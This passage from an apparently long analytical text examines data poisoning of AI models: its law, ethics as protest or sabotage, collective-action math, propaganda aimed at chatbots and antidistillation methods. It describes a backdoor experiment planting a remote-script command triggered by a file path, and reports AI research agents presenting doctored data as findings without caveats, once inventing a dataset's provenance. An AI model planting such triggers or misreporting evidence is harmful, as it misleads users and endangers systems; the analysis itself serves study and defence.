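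Users who are harmed might sue the artist for negligence. They would have to show that the artist owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their injury. An American appeal court considered a case similar to the imaginary mushroom app in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, eaten a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The court held that the publisher was not liable because it had no duty to check the author's facts.

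The illustrator with the altered chanterelles couldn't confidently rely on that decision, because the publisher didn't know about the errors, while she created hers deliberately and on a subject where it could kill. Even so, the charity's failure to test its app might mean that she isn't legally responsible. A user who gets a cat instead of a dog has no realistic claim against her, because negligence law rarely compensates people for disappointment or purely financial loss.

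### What the AI Act asks of providers

The EU's AI Act treats data poisoning as a security problem for developers. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Paragraph 5, which Schöttner quotes, requires their safeguards to include, where appropriate, measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attempts to manipulate the training data. It also covers tampering with pretrained components, which matters to developers who fine-tune someone else's network.

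The duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. High-risk systems include many medical devices and programs that sort job applications or assess people's credit. A general image generator normally isn't high-risk, so Article 15 generally doesn't apply to the models that Nightshade targets. The provider can comply by discarding or cleaning suspicious files.

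The article doesn't make poisoning an offence or distinguish artists from saboteurs. Its main effect on the dispute over responsibility is to make it harder for a diagnostic program's provider to blame poisoned data if the provider never checked for it. Article 5 of the Act helps Alice more directly than any cloak, because it bans AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photos from the internet.

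### Is removing a cloak circumvention?

Many countries forbid breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. If the law treated a cloak as such a lock, a trainer who removed it might be liable even if the training itself was lawful.

In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans circumventing a measure that "effectively controls access to a work". Authors Alliance's *Suno, Yout, Perplexity AI and §1201* (2025) quotes the wording that such a measure must require "the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, before anyone can get access. A password meets this test, but Glaze doesn't, because cloaks are designed to let anyone open and view the painting.

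The section also protects measures that limit the *exercise of a copyright owner's rights*, such as software that prevents copying. A cloak doesn't clearly meet this definition, set out in the US Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, because it doesn't stop anyone copying the file. It makes imitations of the artist's style fail, but copyright doesn't protect style. This part of the law also applies only to people who make or supply circumvention tools. It might conceivably cover the distributor of a program like LightShed, but not a company that builds its own and keeps it in-house.

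Existing rulings give artists little encouragement. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* reports that in *Hattler v. Ashton* (2017), a California court held that a measure which lets people see a work but restricts copying is not an access control. Companies accused of scraping YouTube now make the same argument, since anyone can watch the videos, but the plaintiffs dispute it. In December 2025, the judge in the New York litigation against OpenAI rejected a publisher's claim that ignoring robots.txt was circumvention, comparing the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. A cloak does more than such a sign because it changes what a model learns, but it doesn't block access to the work either.

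European law leaves more room to treat a cloak as a protected measure. The EU's 2001 copyright directive protects technology designed to restrict acts that the rightholder hasn't authorised, and its examples include encryption, scrambling "or other transformation of the work". A cloak transforms the work to restrict an unauthorised use. In *Nintendo v PC Box* (2014), the Court of Justice read the definition broadly, though it told national courts to consider whether a measure goes further than necessary. Unlike the American rule on copy controls, the directive bans circumvention itself, if the person knew or should have known what they were doing. A trainer who routinely shrinks every picture could plead ignorance, unless they run a Glaze detector.

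The artist would still have to show that the cloak *effectively* controls use of the work. The directive requires a measure to achieve its protective purpose, and a trainer would cite the published research on how easily cloaks fail. No European court appears to have ruled on a cloak.

Neither law fits marks well, because marks don't restrict anything. A separate American provision, section 1202, forbids removing information that identifies a work's author or owner if the removal is meant to enable or hide infringement. A watermark that encodes the artist's name might qualify as such information, but a secret random direction probably wouldn't, because nobody can learn anything from it until the artist reveals the key.

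### No test case so far

There seem to be no reports of anyone being prosecuted or sued for poisoning their own published work. The closest a court has come to the issue is a dispute over an expert witness. Sarah Andersen and other artists, who are suing Stability AI and other makers of image generators, wanted Ben Zhao to examine the companies' source code and training data. The companies objected that his tools were meant to "poison" and "disrupt" models like theirs.

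In July 2025 a magistrate judge refused to let Zhao see the confidential material. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendants' Request Regarding Disclosure to Dr. Zhao* (2025) found that his research put him in "functional competition" with the companies and that he might unintentionally use what he had learned. Judge William Orrick upheld the order in August, adding that Zhao could still testify without seeing the material.

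The magistrate judge also called Zhao's decision to keep developing such tools "a wholly legitimate choice". She was not ruling on liability, since nobody had accused Zhao or any Nightshade user of breaking the law. She declined to consider the artists' argument that the tools harm only companies that misappropriate art, because the case is about whether the companies did so.

To prove that an artist's pictures damaged its model, a company suing her would have to admit that it had trained on them, and would probably have to open its training data to her lawyers.

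## Protest, sabotage and bargaining power

No court has yet decided whether people may poison their own published work, and some defenders of poisoning think it could be justified even if a court called it a crime. The self-defence argument covers an illustrator who alters paintings that a company is about to take, but not a programmer who has published nothing and spreads faulty code to spoil other people's models. Nobody has taken anything from the programmer, so he needs a justification other than protecting his own data.

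People who poison data might be protesting, which means trying to get the public to end a practice by telling them it is unjust. They might instead want to sabotage the technology, and not care whether anyone hears about it as long as the models get worse. Or they might be pressing AI companies to pay for data or ask permission. This pressure works only if they can stop poisoning data once the companies give in, whereas saboteurs never intend to stop.

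### Poisoning as civil disobedience

In April 2026 three academics at Monash University argued in The Conversation that data poisoning may be a form of civil disobedience. They place it in the tradition of Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus, and of workers who put salt in hotel sugar bowls or broke farm machinery. They argue that poisoning may be ethical, even if it is unlawful, when AI companies operate with the state's approval in ways that damage people's rights to privacy, copyright, safe work or education. The aims they consider include preventing mass unemployment and protecting elections, so a poisoner need not own any of the data involved.

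The philosopher John Rawls called civil disobedience "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system", but he set strict conditions for it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he defines it as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change a law or government policy. Those who commit it accept the penalty to show that they respect the law in general. He considers it normally justified only against a clear and serious injustice, after ordinary political appeals have failed.

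Nonviolence is the easiest condition for a poisoner to meet. An image generator that draws a cat when asked for a dog injures nobody, but false text about medicine could. The Monash academics themselves warn that people trust AI systems too much, so poisoning could add to the harms it is supposed to resist.

The requirement that civil disobedience be conscientious excludes some artists with a good grievance. Rawls thought that civil disobedience must appeal to principles of justice that the public shares, and can't rest only on the interests of one person or group. An illustrator who poisons her pictures just to get a licence fee is bargaining, so she doesn't meet this condition. She would meet it if she objected on principle, for example because she thinks no company should decide alone what happens to everybody's work.

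It is too early to say whether poisoning is a last resort. Rawls asked people to appeal in good faith until further appeals seemed pointless, not to exhaust every legal remedy. Artists have sued, lobbied and opted out for several years, but American courts still disagree about whether training is fair use, so legal appeals haven't plainly failed. This disagreement also makes it hard to call the injustice clear.

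Secret poisoning fails the publicity condition for civil disobedience. Rawls compared civil disobedience to public speech, and someone who hides a perturbation in a picture and tells nobody has not communicated anything. She hasn't accepted a penalty either, because nobody knows whom to punish. Rosa Parks is therefore an awkward model for secret poisoning, since the other passengers saw her refuse and the police arrested her.

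Poisoning can be done openly, as with the labelled repositories that *CoProtector* proposes. A group of artists could likewise sign a public statement that they have poisoned a tenth of their pictures, without saying which. Trainers might then avoid all the group's pictures, which the artists would welcome.

A Reddit forum devoted to poisoning had 46,000 followers by August 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members once spread a false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies, in posts that no human reader could have taken seriously, and DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated it for a while. Reddit left the forum alone because it considers the content "clearly satire". The campaign is public, though its members use pseudonyms. Getting a false story into a tool that summarises web pages on demand, as the forum did, is much easier than changing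 what a model learns in training.

### Disobedience that isn't civil

Many philosophers think Rawls asked for too much. Kimberley Brownlee points out that advance notice often lets the authorities prevent the act. She argues that people who release animals from a laboratory at night can still act openly in the sense that matters if they admit it soon afterwards and explain why. An illustrator could do the same once a company had released a model trained on her poisoned images, although she would rarely know when that had happened.

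Candice Delmas goes further in *A Duty to Resist* (2018), arguing that covert or evasive lawbreaking can be justified even though it isn't civil. People who secretly helped slaves to escape in the United States, for example, would have helped nobody by announcing it. This is a better defence of hidden poison than the one from Monash, but covert resistance that sends no message needs results to justify it. Those who hid fugitives could point to the people they had freed, whereas nobody has shown that hidden poison has changed a commercial model. Delmas also expects resisters to respect other people's basic interests, so the harm to a model's users still counts.

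In *AI poisoning*, a reply to the Monash article, Wilkowski (2026) doubts that poisoning amounts to resistance. Each artist has to find and apply the tools herself, the companies update their defences, and the exploitation of creative work continues. He argues that an effective attack would have to make AI useless for at least some critical purposes.

That standard is too high for a protest. Parks's refusal to give up her seat didn't desegregate the buses on its own, but it set off a boycott because people knew what she had done. Tens of thousands of Black residents stayed off the buses for 13 months, until segregation on public transport was held unconstitutional. Wilkowski's objection is therefore strong against hidden poison, which can't inspire anyone to join in.

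### Damaging AI because it is dangerous

Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the founders of Poison Fountain, which sends crawlers faulty code, state on their website that "machine intelligence is a threat to the human species" and that they want to damage machine intelligence in response. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has warned of the same danger. They don't complain that anyone took their work. One insider told The Register that regulation can't stop a technology that has already spread around the world, and that "what's left is weapons."

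Even if the people behind Poison Fountain are right about the threat, poisoned data can affect only models later trained on it, not those that people have already downloaded. The insider despairs of regulation because models have already spread, but that spread limits poisoning just as much. At best, Poison Fountain could slow the arrival of better models.

Delay might still be very useful. If the danger comes from systems much more capable than today's, every extra month gives governments and safety researchers time to prepare. People might also learn not to rely on models if the models get worse. In the Hacker News discussion *Poison Fountain*, one participant welcomed the prospect of unstable models, because a loss of trust in their output "cannot come soon enough". According to Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*, the pseudonymous developer of the crawler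 trap Nepenthes suggests that resistance on a larger scale could slow investment in AI.

Another participant took the opposing view that poisoners will only make models "unstable and unsafe". This is worth taking seriously because poison may do little to reduce a model's abilities while leaving some hidden faults in it. Developers will probably notice if a new model writes worse programs and fix it before release, so the remaining flaws will tend to be those their tests missed.

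Recent research suggests that such faults can last. 凤凰网科技's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an experiment by researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on text of which 0.1% was poisoned, then turned them into agents that can run commands on a computer. The poison, which looked like ordinary programmers' notes, taught the models to respond to any file path containing the word "anthropic" with a command that would run a remote script. Further training on entirely clean data didn't remove this behaviour, and larger models learned it more readily. In 92.7% of tests with the trigger, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, while the command never appeared in tests without the trigger.

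The experiment shows that a developer can't count on later training to erase what a model learned from bad data. All the poisoned data in the experiment trained the model towards the same behaviour, whereas Poison Fountain's errors are scattered, so the result isn't evidence that Poison Fountain could plant a backdoor.

A sceptic in the same discussion asked whether the project would just entrench the current oligopoly, since the largest companies are best able to filter out poison. Another expected AI companies to use the material as free practice in filtering.

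Poisoning would have to make models much worse to cause a delay that gave people time to prepare; a 1% decline would not be enough. A much smaller effect could still be dangerous, since a single hidden fault can matter in an agent that runs commands. Nothing published so far suggests that Poison Fountain has had either effect, but if it has any, it seems more likely to add to the danger than to reduce it.

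### Data as a source of leverage

People who break machines are often called Luddites, after the English textile workers who smashed looms in the early 1800s. Agnew, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Technologies of Resistance to AI*, point out that the Luddites objected to looms that drove down wages by making poorer cloth in larger quantities, not to automation as such. Many artists and writers, likewise, can accept generative AI but want to change the terms on which companies build it.

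Agnew and colleagues, who all worked at Google DeepMind, think people should be able to resist AI systems that harm them. They assess each method of resistance by whose consent it needs, whether ordinary people can use it, whether it works in time and what it risks. Audits and ethical guidelines achieve nothing unless the company acts on them, but people can withhold or alter their data without asking anyone. Almost anybody can withhold data, though poisoning it may take technical skill.

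*Data Leverage*, by Nicholas Vincent and colleagues, gives the idea its name. Data leverage is the power that people have over technology companies because the companies' products depend on data from the public. People can use it in three ways:

- In a *data strike*, they withhold their data or delete it.
- In data poisoning, they supply data that makes the product worse.
- In *conscious data contribution*, they give their data to a competitor whose practices they prefer.

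A data strike by a small group does little harm to a company that already has a great deal of data, because additional data brings diminishing returns. When Huang and colleagues left out a fifth of CIFAR-10, for example, accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. Strikers can have more effect by concentrating on one subject, such as a single genre in a film recommender. A small group can also help a competitor that has little data, since each addition improves its system more. *Data Leverage* cites an estimate that a fifth of a system's users could bring a rival to about 80% of the best performance it could achieve.

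Poisoning can give a small group more power than a data strike would, because each altered item cancels out some of the clean ones. That advantage disappears if the company finds and deletes the altered items. The company then loses no more than it would in a data strike, and a small strike hardly hurts a large company.

Some people might want a company to delete their data. AdNauseam, a browser extension, clicks on every advertisement a user sees, which makes the record of that user's clicks useless. An advertising company that wants reliable data has to discard the record, so the user gets a deletion the company might have refused if asked.

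*Data Leverage* also suggests that a group could poison its data and then demand something in return for the "antidote". Paying a single Nightshade user does little for a company, because its collection still contains thousands of other people's altered pictures. A large group could make payment worthwhile by offering clean originals along with a licence. The offer is worth less if the company can clean the pictures itself. The offer also looks more like extortion the further the damage spreads beyond the group's own work.

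The Monash academics mention false edits to Wikipedia as a way for anybody to poison AI. But *Data Leverage* warns that vandalising shared resources will probably do much more harm than good, because it hurts readers and small developers as well as large ones.

### How large a group has to be

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how many people have to act together to steer a model. Suppose a fraction α of the people who supply a platform's data form a group. They all add the same signal to their items, such as an unusual symbol in a résumé, and attach the same label, such as "database administrator". If P₀ describes everybody's ordinary data and P* the group's altered data, the platform trains on the mixture

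P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀

The group succeeds when the model gives the chosen label to new items that carry the signal. For a classifier that learns the mixture perfectly, the smallest group that can succeed with probability *S* is no larger than

α = Δξ / (1 − *S* + Δξ)

Here ξ is the share of ordinary items that already contain the signal. Δ, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how much less likely the chosen label is than the most likely label on those items. The group has to outweigh only the ordinary data that contains its signal, so a small group is enough if the signal is rare.

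If one résumé in 10,000 already contains the symbol and Δ has its worst-case value of 1, an α of 0.0001 / (0.1 + 0.0001), or about 0.1%, is enough for a 90% success rate. On a platform with 25,000 résumés, that is 25 people. If one résumé in 20 already contained the symbol, the formula would give a third of the platform, or more than 8,000 people.

The researchers tested this in more than 2,000 training runs on real résumés from a freelancing platform. They fine-tuned a small language model on 25,000 résumés to recognise computing skills. In some of the résumés, they inserted a rarely used dash after every 20 words and changed the label to one they had chosen. The model then reliably gave that label to new résumés with the dash, even when the researchers had altered fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés (0.5%).

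The group found it harder to succeed when it could change the text but not the label. It then had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the chosen label, or between 1% and 5% of the whole collection. Even then, the model only added the label to its list and didn't consistently rank it first. Artists are in much the same position when a trainer replaces their captions.

The formula assumes a perfect learner, for which a signal nobody else uses would need almost no participants, but real networks have to see a signal often enough to learn it. In 2024, Hardt and colleagues corrected the part of their analysis that covers imperfect classifiers. The correction doesn't affect the formula above.

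Their result also doesn't cover attempts to make a model worse in general. The freelancers gain control over how the model treats résumés with the dash, while everyone else's results stay much the same. That suits workers who want a platform to treat them better, and it might suit artists who want to mark their pictures. But artists who want to corrupt what a model learns about the word "dragon" have to outweigh everyone else's pictures of dragons.

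### Getting people to join, and to agree

Even a small group may never form, because people can benefit without taking part. Hardt and colleagues describe this with a simple model. Let *c* be the cost of joining and γ the share of the benefit that outsiders get anyway. With full success worth 1, joining makes sense for a self-interested person only if

*S*(α) > *c* / (1 − γ)

where *S*(α) is how well a group of the current size succeeds. Suppose that altering her files costs an illustrator a tenth of what full success would bring her. If outsiders get half the benefit, she should join once the group has a success rate above 20%. If they get 95%, the threshold is 2, which no group can reach.

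Free-riding is a serious problem for Nightshade as a bargaining tool. If enough poisoned images pushed companies into paying for pictures, artists who had poisoned nothing would get paid too. Glaze does not have this problem because it mainly protects the style of the artist who uses it. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) lists free-riding among the classic difficulties of collective action. Unions have long dealt with it by offering members extra benefits or by covering the costs of organising.

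People who do join have to follow the same plan. Karan and Vincent (2025) found in *Sync or Sink* that poor coordination could cut a group's success rate from 100% to just under 60%. In some cases, a group with four times as much noise in its data did worse than a better organised group half its size. A forum with 46,000 followers who each make up their own jokes may therefore have less influence on a model than its size suggests.

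Separate groups can also undermine each other. In experiments on text classification and recommendations, *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found that a group's success could fall from nearly 100% to nearly 25% when a second group acted at the same time. In other cases, one group unintentionally helped the other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends the theory to any number of groups and finds that the result depends on their sizes and how closely their aims align.

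Groups that don't know about each other can hardly plan for this. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, derive bounds that each group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the others' sizes and strategies. All of this work concerns classifiers and recommenders, so it offers only rough guidance to artists who want to influence an image generator. None of these studies has shown a group winning better terms from a company.

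### When robust models suppress dissent

In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) ask whom a model protects if nobody can manipulate it. Most security researchers treat such a model as an improvement. A face recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a defence against masks works on both. People subject to such systems often can't opt out or vote on them, and interfering with them may be their only way to object.

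They imagine a government that uses face recognition against a peaceful protest. The protesters put on masks, and the government adopts software that recognises partly covered faces. The protesters switch to clothing with patterns that confuse the software, and the government trains its system to ignore the patterns. When the protesters try specially printed glasses, the government stops relying on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. Each side is only responding to the other, but the protesters end up under closer surveillance than when they started.

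Hardening a model so that it doesn't leak training data protects people's privacy, but it also makes the company's conduct harder to check. Membership inference, for example, can help someone find out whether a face recognition company has used her photo, which she may need to know before she can sue. Similarly, attacks that reconstruct a lender's model may be the only way to discover that it takes race into account.

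The argument has a limit, because the same defences protect patients from a sabotaged diagnostic program. Albert and colleagues want companies that sell AI systems to limit abuse without leaving models weak. They want these companies to turn away customers with poor human rights records, refuse to harden systems against protesters, and build in logs and automatic shut-offs. They admit that similar voluntary measures have struggled to restrain makers of commercial spyware.

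Such promises would have done little for people who cloaked their photos with Fawkes, because ordinary progress in face recognition was enough to defeat the cloaks. Smart argues that it is often better to restrict how the police and others may use face recognition, since people then wouldn't need to fool it.

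## The same methods used for propaganda, fraud and commercial advantage

Stricter rules for the police would help Alice, but other people can use methods like hers for worse purposes. A government can publish false stories for chatbots to repeat, and a fraudster can doctor research data. AI companies can also spoil their models' answers for rivals who copy them. Nover's *Warning* describes data poisoning as a kind of cyberattack but counts Nightshade as a defence. The difference might lie in the poisoner's aim, the target, whose data the poisoner alters, or who gets hurt.

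### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a Moscow-based group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and government agencies. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about 66 a day for each site. Few people seem to read the articles. The Decoder reported that one site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than readers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming" (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025).

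NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, then tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in about a third of their answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, found much less disinformation in chatbots' answers. They put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked stories to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Of the answers, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites. When a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) tried two of NewsGuard's stories on ChatGPT and Copilot, both chatbots called the stories false and linked to fact-checkers.

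Alyukov and colleagues blame most of the references on *data voids*, subjects on which reliable outlets have published so little that a search finds mainly propaganda. Data voids explain why a chatbot cites propaganda sites, but they don't rule out grooming, because somebody may have filled the void on purpose. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, describes voids as a likely target for hostile states. One study used only 15 stories and the other only 13 prompts, so neither percentage is a good estimate of how often ordinary users encounter the network's claims. NewsGuard asked only about falsehoods the network had promoted, so its figure is probably an overestimate.

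### Learned in training or found by searching

Both studies tested chatbots as the public uses them, and many chatbots now search the web. When someone asks about the news, these chatbots fetch a few pages and summarise them, which doesn't change the model's weights. NewsGuard wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data" (quoted in Meduza, 2025). The Alliance for Securing Democracy goes further and says that the articles end up in training data. But a chatbot that links to a Pravda page may have found it in a search. To show that a model had learned the story in training, researchers would have to repeat the questions with search switched off.

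In a data void, one page can mislead a chatbot that searches the web, but influencing a model through training usually takes far more text. If the network's articles average 700 tokens, which is a guess, a year's output comes to 2.5 billion tokens, or about 0.02% of a training set of 15 trillion. That is more than ten times the share of vaccine misinformation that measurably worsened the models of Alber, Yang and colleagues. But most of the network's articles are copies, and trainers delete repeated documents, so much less would remain in the training set. An effect on training is possible, but the evidence so far doesn't establish one.

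The remedies also differ, since a company can drop 150 websites from its search results in a day, but correcting a trained model takes further training.

### Doctored research data

*Distributed Denial of Science*, published in July 2026, tested a fraud that nobody has yet observed. A fraudster downloads a genuine dataset, changes it to support a false conclusion and uploads it to an open repository. An honest scientist asks an AI system to investigate the subject, and the system finds the doctored data on its own. If the scientist publishes the result in good faith, the fraudster can cite it as independent confirmation. The paper compares this with the tobacco industry's funding of favourable studies, which used to take a great deal of money.

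The researchers doctored datasets on five subjects, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars. The hiring data ended in 2021 and showed little recent change in the gap in employer callbacks between minority applicants and others. They added invented studies from later years, which widened the gap in one version and narrowed it in the other. They also wrote a misleading description for each dataset.

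Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, three AI systems that can search for data and analyse it, then received research requests that mentioned no dataset. There were 450 runs, covering two versions of each dataset, three wordings of each request and five repetitions. The systems downloaded the doctored data in 84% of runs. They reported false findings without any caveat in just under half of runs, ranging from 31% for Codex to 62% for Gemini. The direction in which the researchers had skewed the data made no real difference to this rate.

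The systems flagged a problem in only 6% of runs, and usually attributed it to an honest mistake. One system described a doctored dataset as coming from a preregistered study, though the files contained no evidence of this.

A fairly simple defence worked well. The researchers told the systems to check where each dataset came from, compare it with others on the subject and look for statistical oddities. The systems then stopped presenting false findings without caveats, though they still used the doctored data in 40% of runs and wrongly advised against genuine datasets in three runs. All five subjects were social questions on which experts disagree, so the fraud might be harder to carry out in physics or medicine. It works only if a system retrieves the doctored data, so a scientist can guard against it without waiting for a better model.

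### How AI companies make their answers harder to copy

AI companies routinely distil their own models, training a small *student* model on the answers of a large *teacher*, but their terms of service forbid rivals to distil these models. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had already attributed 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three of the six in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Both Anthropic and the US government have an interest in the accusation.

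A company can watermark its answers and later test a rival's model for the watermark, as with the marked text described earlier. This can prove that the rival used the answers, but it does not prevent that use. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to deny the rival any benefit by altering the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer.

The company doesn't know what student its rival will train, so it uses a stand-in, much as an artist uses a surrogate model. It works out which small change to the stand-in's weights would make it worse at, say, maths problems, and keeps a second copy with that change. Each time the teacher is about to write a token, both copies rate the candidates. If the worsened copy gives a candidate a higher probability than the original does, training on that token would tend to make a student worse. The program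 therefore makes the teacher more likely to choose it:

P(token) ∝ exp[ log *p*(token) / τ + λΔ ], where Δ = [ log *q*(token; θ + ε*g*) − log *q*(token; θ) ] / ε

Here *p* is the teacher's probability for the token, τ is the usual randomness setting, and *q* is the probability given by the stand-in, whose weights are θ. *g* is the direction in which the stand-in's error rises fastest, and ε is a small step in that direction. λ determines how much quality the company gives up, like the visibility budget for a picture.

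In the main test, the student was a different kind of model from the stand-in. The teacher could still solve 70% of the problems when training on its reasoning left the student worse than it would have been without distillation. Simply making the teacher's writing more random had that effect only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the damage largely disappears if the rival trains the student further, unless the teacher's answers are too poor to sell. The method can also annoy paying customers. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that a protected model sometimes answered an English question correctly but switched to another language while reasoning.

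Later methods try to make the changes less obvious. *Hiding in Plain Sight: Detectability-Aware Antidistillation of Reasoning Models* (2026), which explicitly treats the task as data poisoning, changes only the few sentences that the rest of the reasoning most depends on.

### Has any company given distillers false data?

No company is publicly known to have given suspected distillers false answers. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was developing safeguards to make its models' outputs less useful for illicit distillation. The same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) mentioned real-time defences that "can degrade student model performance", without explaining how they work. Javaheri and colleagues point out that Claude, GPT and Gemini models show users only summaries of their reasoning. These summaries withhold information but don't necessarily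 mislead anyone.

The closest thing to evidence of false data is the source code of Claude Code, which Anthropic published by mistake in March 2026, as the company confirmed to Fortune (2026). The developer alex000kim (2026) found a switch in it that makes the program request "fake tools" from Anthropic's server. Tools are programs that an AI agent can call, and adding invented ones to the agent's list would pollute the training data of anyone recording the traffic. The leaked program runs on the user's computer, so its code shows the request but not the server's response. The switch also depended on a setting that Anthropic could turn on or off. The leak therefore shows that Anthropic's engineers built at least part of such a system, but not that a distiller ever received false data from it.

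The September advisory recommends something milder. Its summary, reprinted in Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, tells companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. SecureWorld's examples are shallower reasoning, changes of style and "alternate correct reasoning paths". The suspect would get correct but less instructive answers, and the company wouldn't disclose the change.

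### What makes a use offensive

The table applies the four possible criteria to these cases and two earlier ones. A use counts as defensive by aim if the poisoner wants to protect something, by target if it affects only trainers who take data without permission, by data if the poisoner alters only their own data, and by harm if it doesn't hurt outsiders.

| Use | Aim | Target | Data | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
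| Nightshade on one's own art | Defensive | Defensive | Defensive | Offensive |
| Pravda network | Offensive | Defensive | Defensive | Offensive |
| Doctored research data | Offensive | Offensive | Unclear | Offensive |
| Poison Fountain | Defensive | Defensive | Defensive | Offensive |
| Antidistillation sampling | Defensive | Defensive | Defensive | Depends on errors |

Judging data poisoning by its aim leads to the wrong conclusion about Poison Fountain. Its founders say they are defending humanity, but almost anyone can describe an attack as the defence of something, and aims are also easy to hide.

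A test based on whom the poisoning targets or whose data it changes would clear the Pravda network, which publishes on its own sites and leaves AI companies to collect the articles without asking. The fraudster's case is unclear because he changes a copy of somebody else's dataset and leaves the original alone. An ownership test can also count against a woman who cloaks a portrait of herself, because the picture may belong to the photographer, even though she is plainly protecting her own face.

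If poisoning is judged by its harm to outsiders, propaganda and fraud are unacceptable, but so is Nightshade. The same standard would allow a company to sabotage a competitor that had taken nothing from it, as long as only the competitor suffered.

A better test is whether the poisoner would be content if everyone left the data alone. An illustrator who wants no part in AI training would be, and so would an AI company worried about distillers. The Pravda network's operators and the fraudster would have failed, because their plans depend on somebody using the data. Poison Fountain's founders also need crawlers to take their pages, so their project is an attack, whether or not they are right about the danger of AI. Two artists can post identical files and still differ on this test, because only one of them hopes that trainers will stay away.

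This test doesn't settle whether a use is justified. The illustrator with the altered chanterelles would have been happy for everyone to ignore her pictures, but she still put strangers at risk. Harm to outsiders has to be judged separately, even when the use is defensive.

### If an artist may poison a scraper, may a company poison a distiller?

An AI company can make most of the same argument as the illustrator. It offers its answers for people to read, forbids training on them and struggles to keep out people who copy them. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with new accounts replacing those Anthropic banned. The company's complaint is stronger than the illustrator's in one way, because its customers agree to its terms when they open an account, whereas the operator of a crawler that visits her site has not agreed to any terms.

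The argument is awkward for companies that, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out, are themselves in court over training on other people's work. If training without permission wrongs nobody, a distiller has mainly broken a contract, which hardly justifies sabotage. If it does wrong people, the company has probably wronged many itself and is poorly placed to complain, though that doesn't entitle a rival to copy its model. An artist who thinks that ignoring a refusal is enough to justify poisoning can't deny a company the same defence merely because she dislikes the company.

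The best reason to treat the two differently is that the company sells its answers. Its customers rely on them, while a visitor to the illustrator's site still sees a painting of a forest. A company that gives false answers to suspected distillers will also give them to honest customers it suspects by mistake. In a hypothetical example, 24,000 of its 10 million accounts belong to distillers, and its detector catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It would flag about 23,800 distillers and 49,900 honest customers, so about two thirds of the accounts receiving false answers would belong to honest customers.

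The company also has remedies milder than poisoning, hardly any of which are available to the illustrator. It can close accounts, check identities, limit use, hide its model's reasoning and call on its lawyers, though fraudulent accounts make these remedies less effective.

Safety might favour the company's case. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a paper from an industry body, warns that a distilled model can copy dangerous abilities without the safeguards that came with them. This gives the company a reason to act that no illustrator has, but it is a reason to make distillation fail. If the rival instead releases a model with hidden errors, the public gets a model that lacks the safeguards and is also less reliable.

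The method therefore matters more than who uses it. If an artist may mark her pictures or make them useless for training, a company may mark its answers and give suspected distillers less to learn from. False statements are hard to justify in either case, and harder for the company because people ask it questions and act on the replies. The correct but less instructive answers described in the advisory are much easier to defend. Secrecy is still a problem because an honest customer can't challenge a downgrade she doesn't know about. According to SecureWorld, the agencies want safety researchers and outside evaluators to be told, since a secretly weakened model would spoil their tests.

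### What toolmakers owe to other people

Releasing a poisoning tool helps some wrongdoers very little. The Pravda network needs only websites, and the researchers who doctored the datasets describe their techniques as cheap and straightforward. Nightshade helps misusers more, because it is free software that performs a calculation few people could program themselves. As with publishing removal methods, how much releasing a tool helps wrongdoers depends largely on what they could already do without it.

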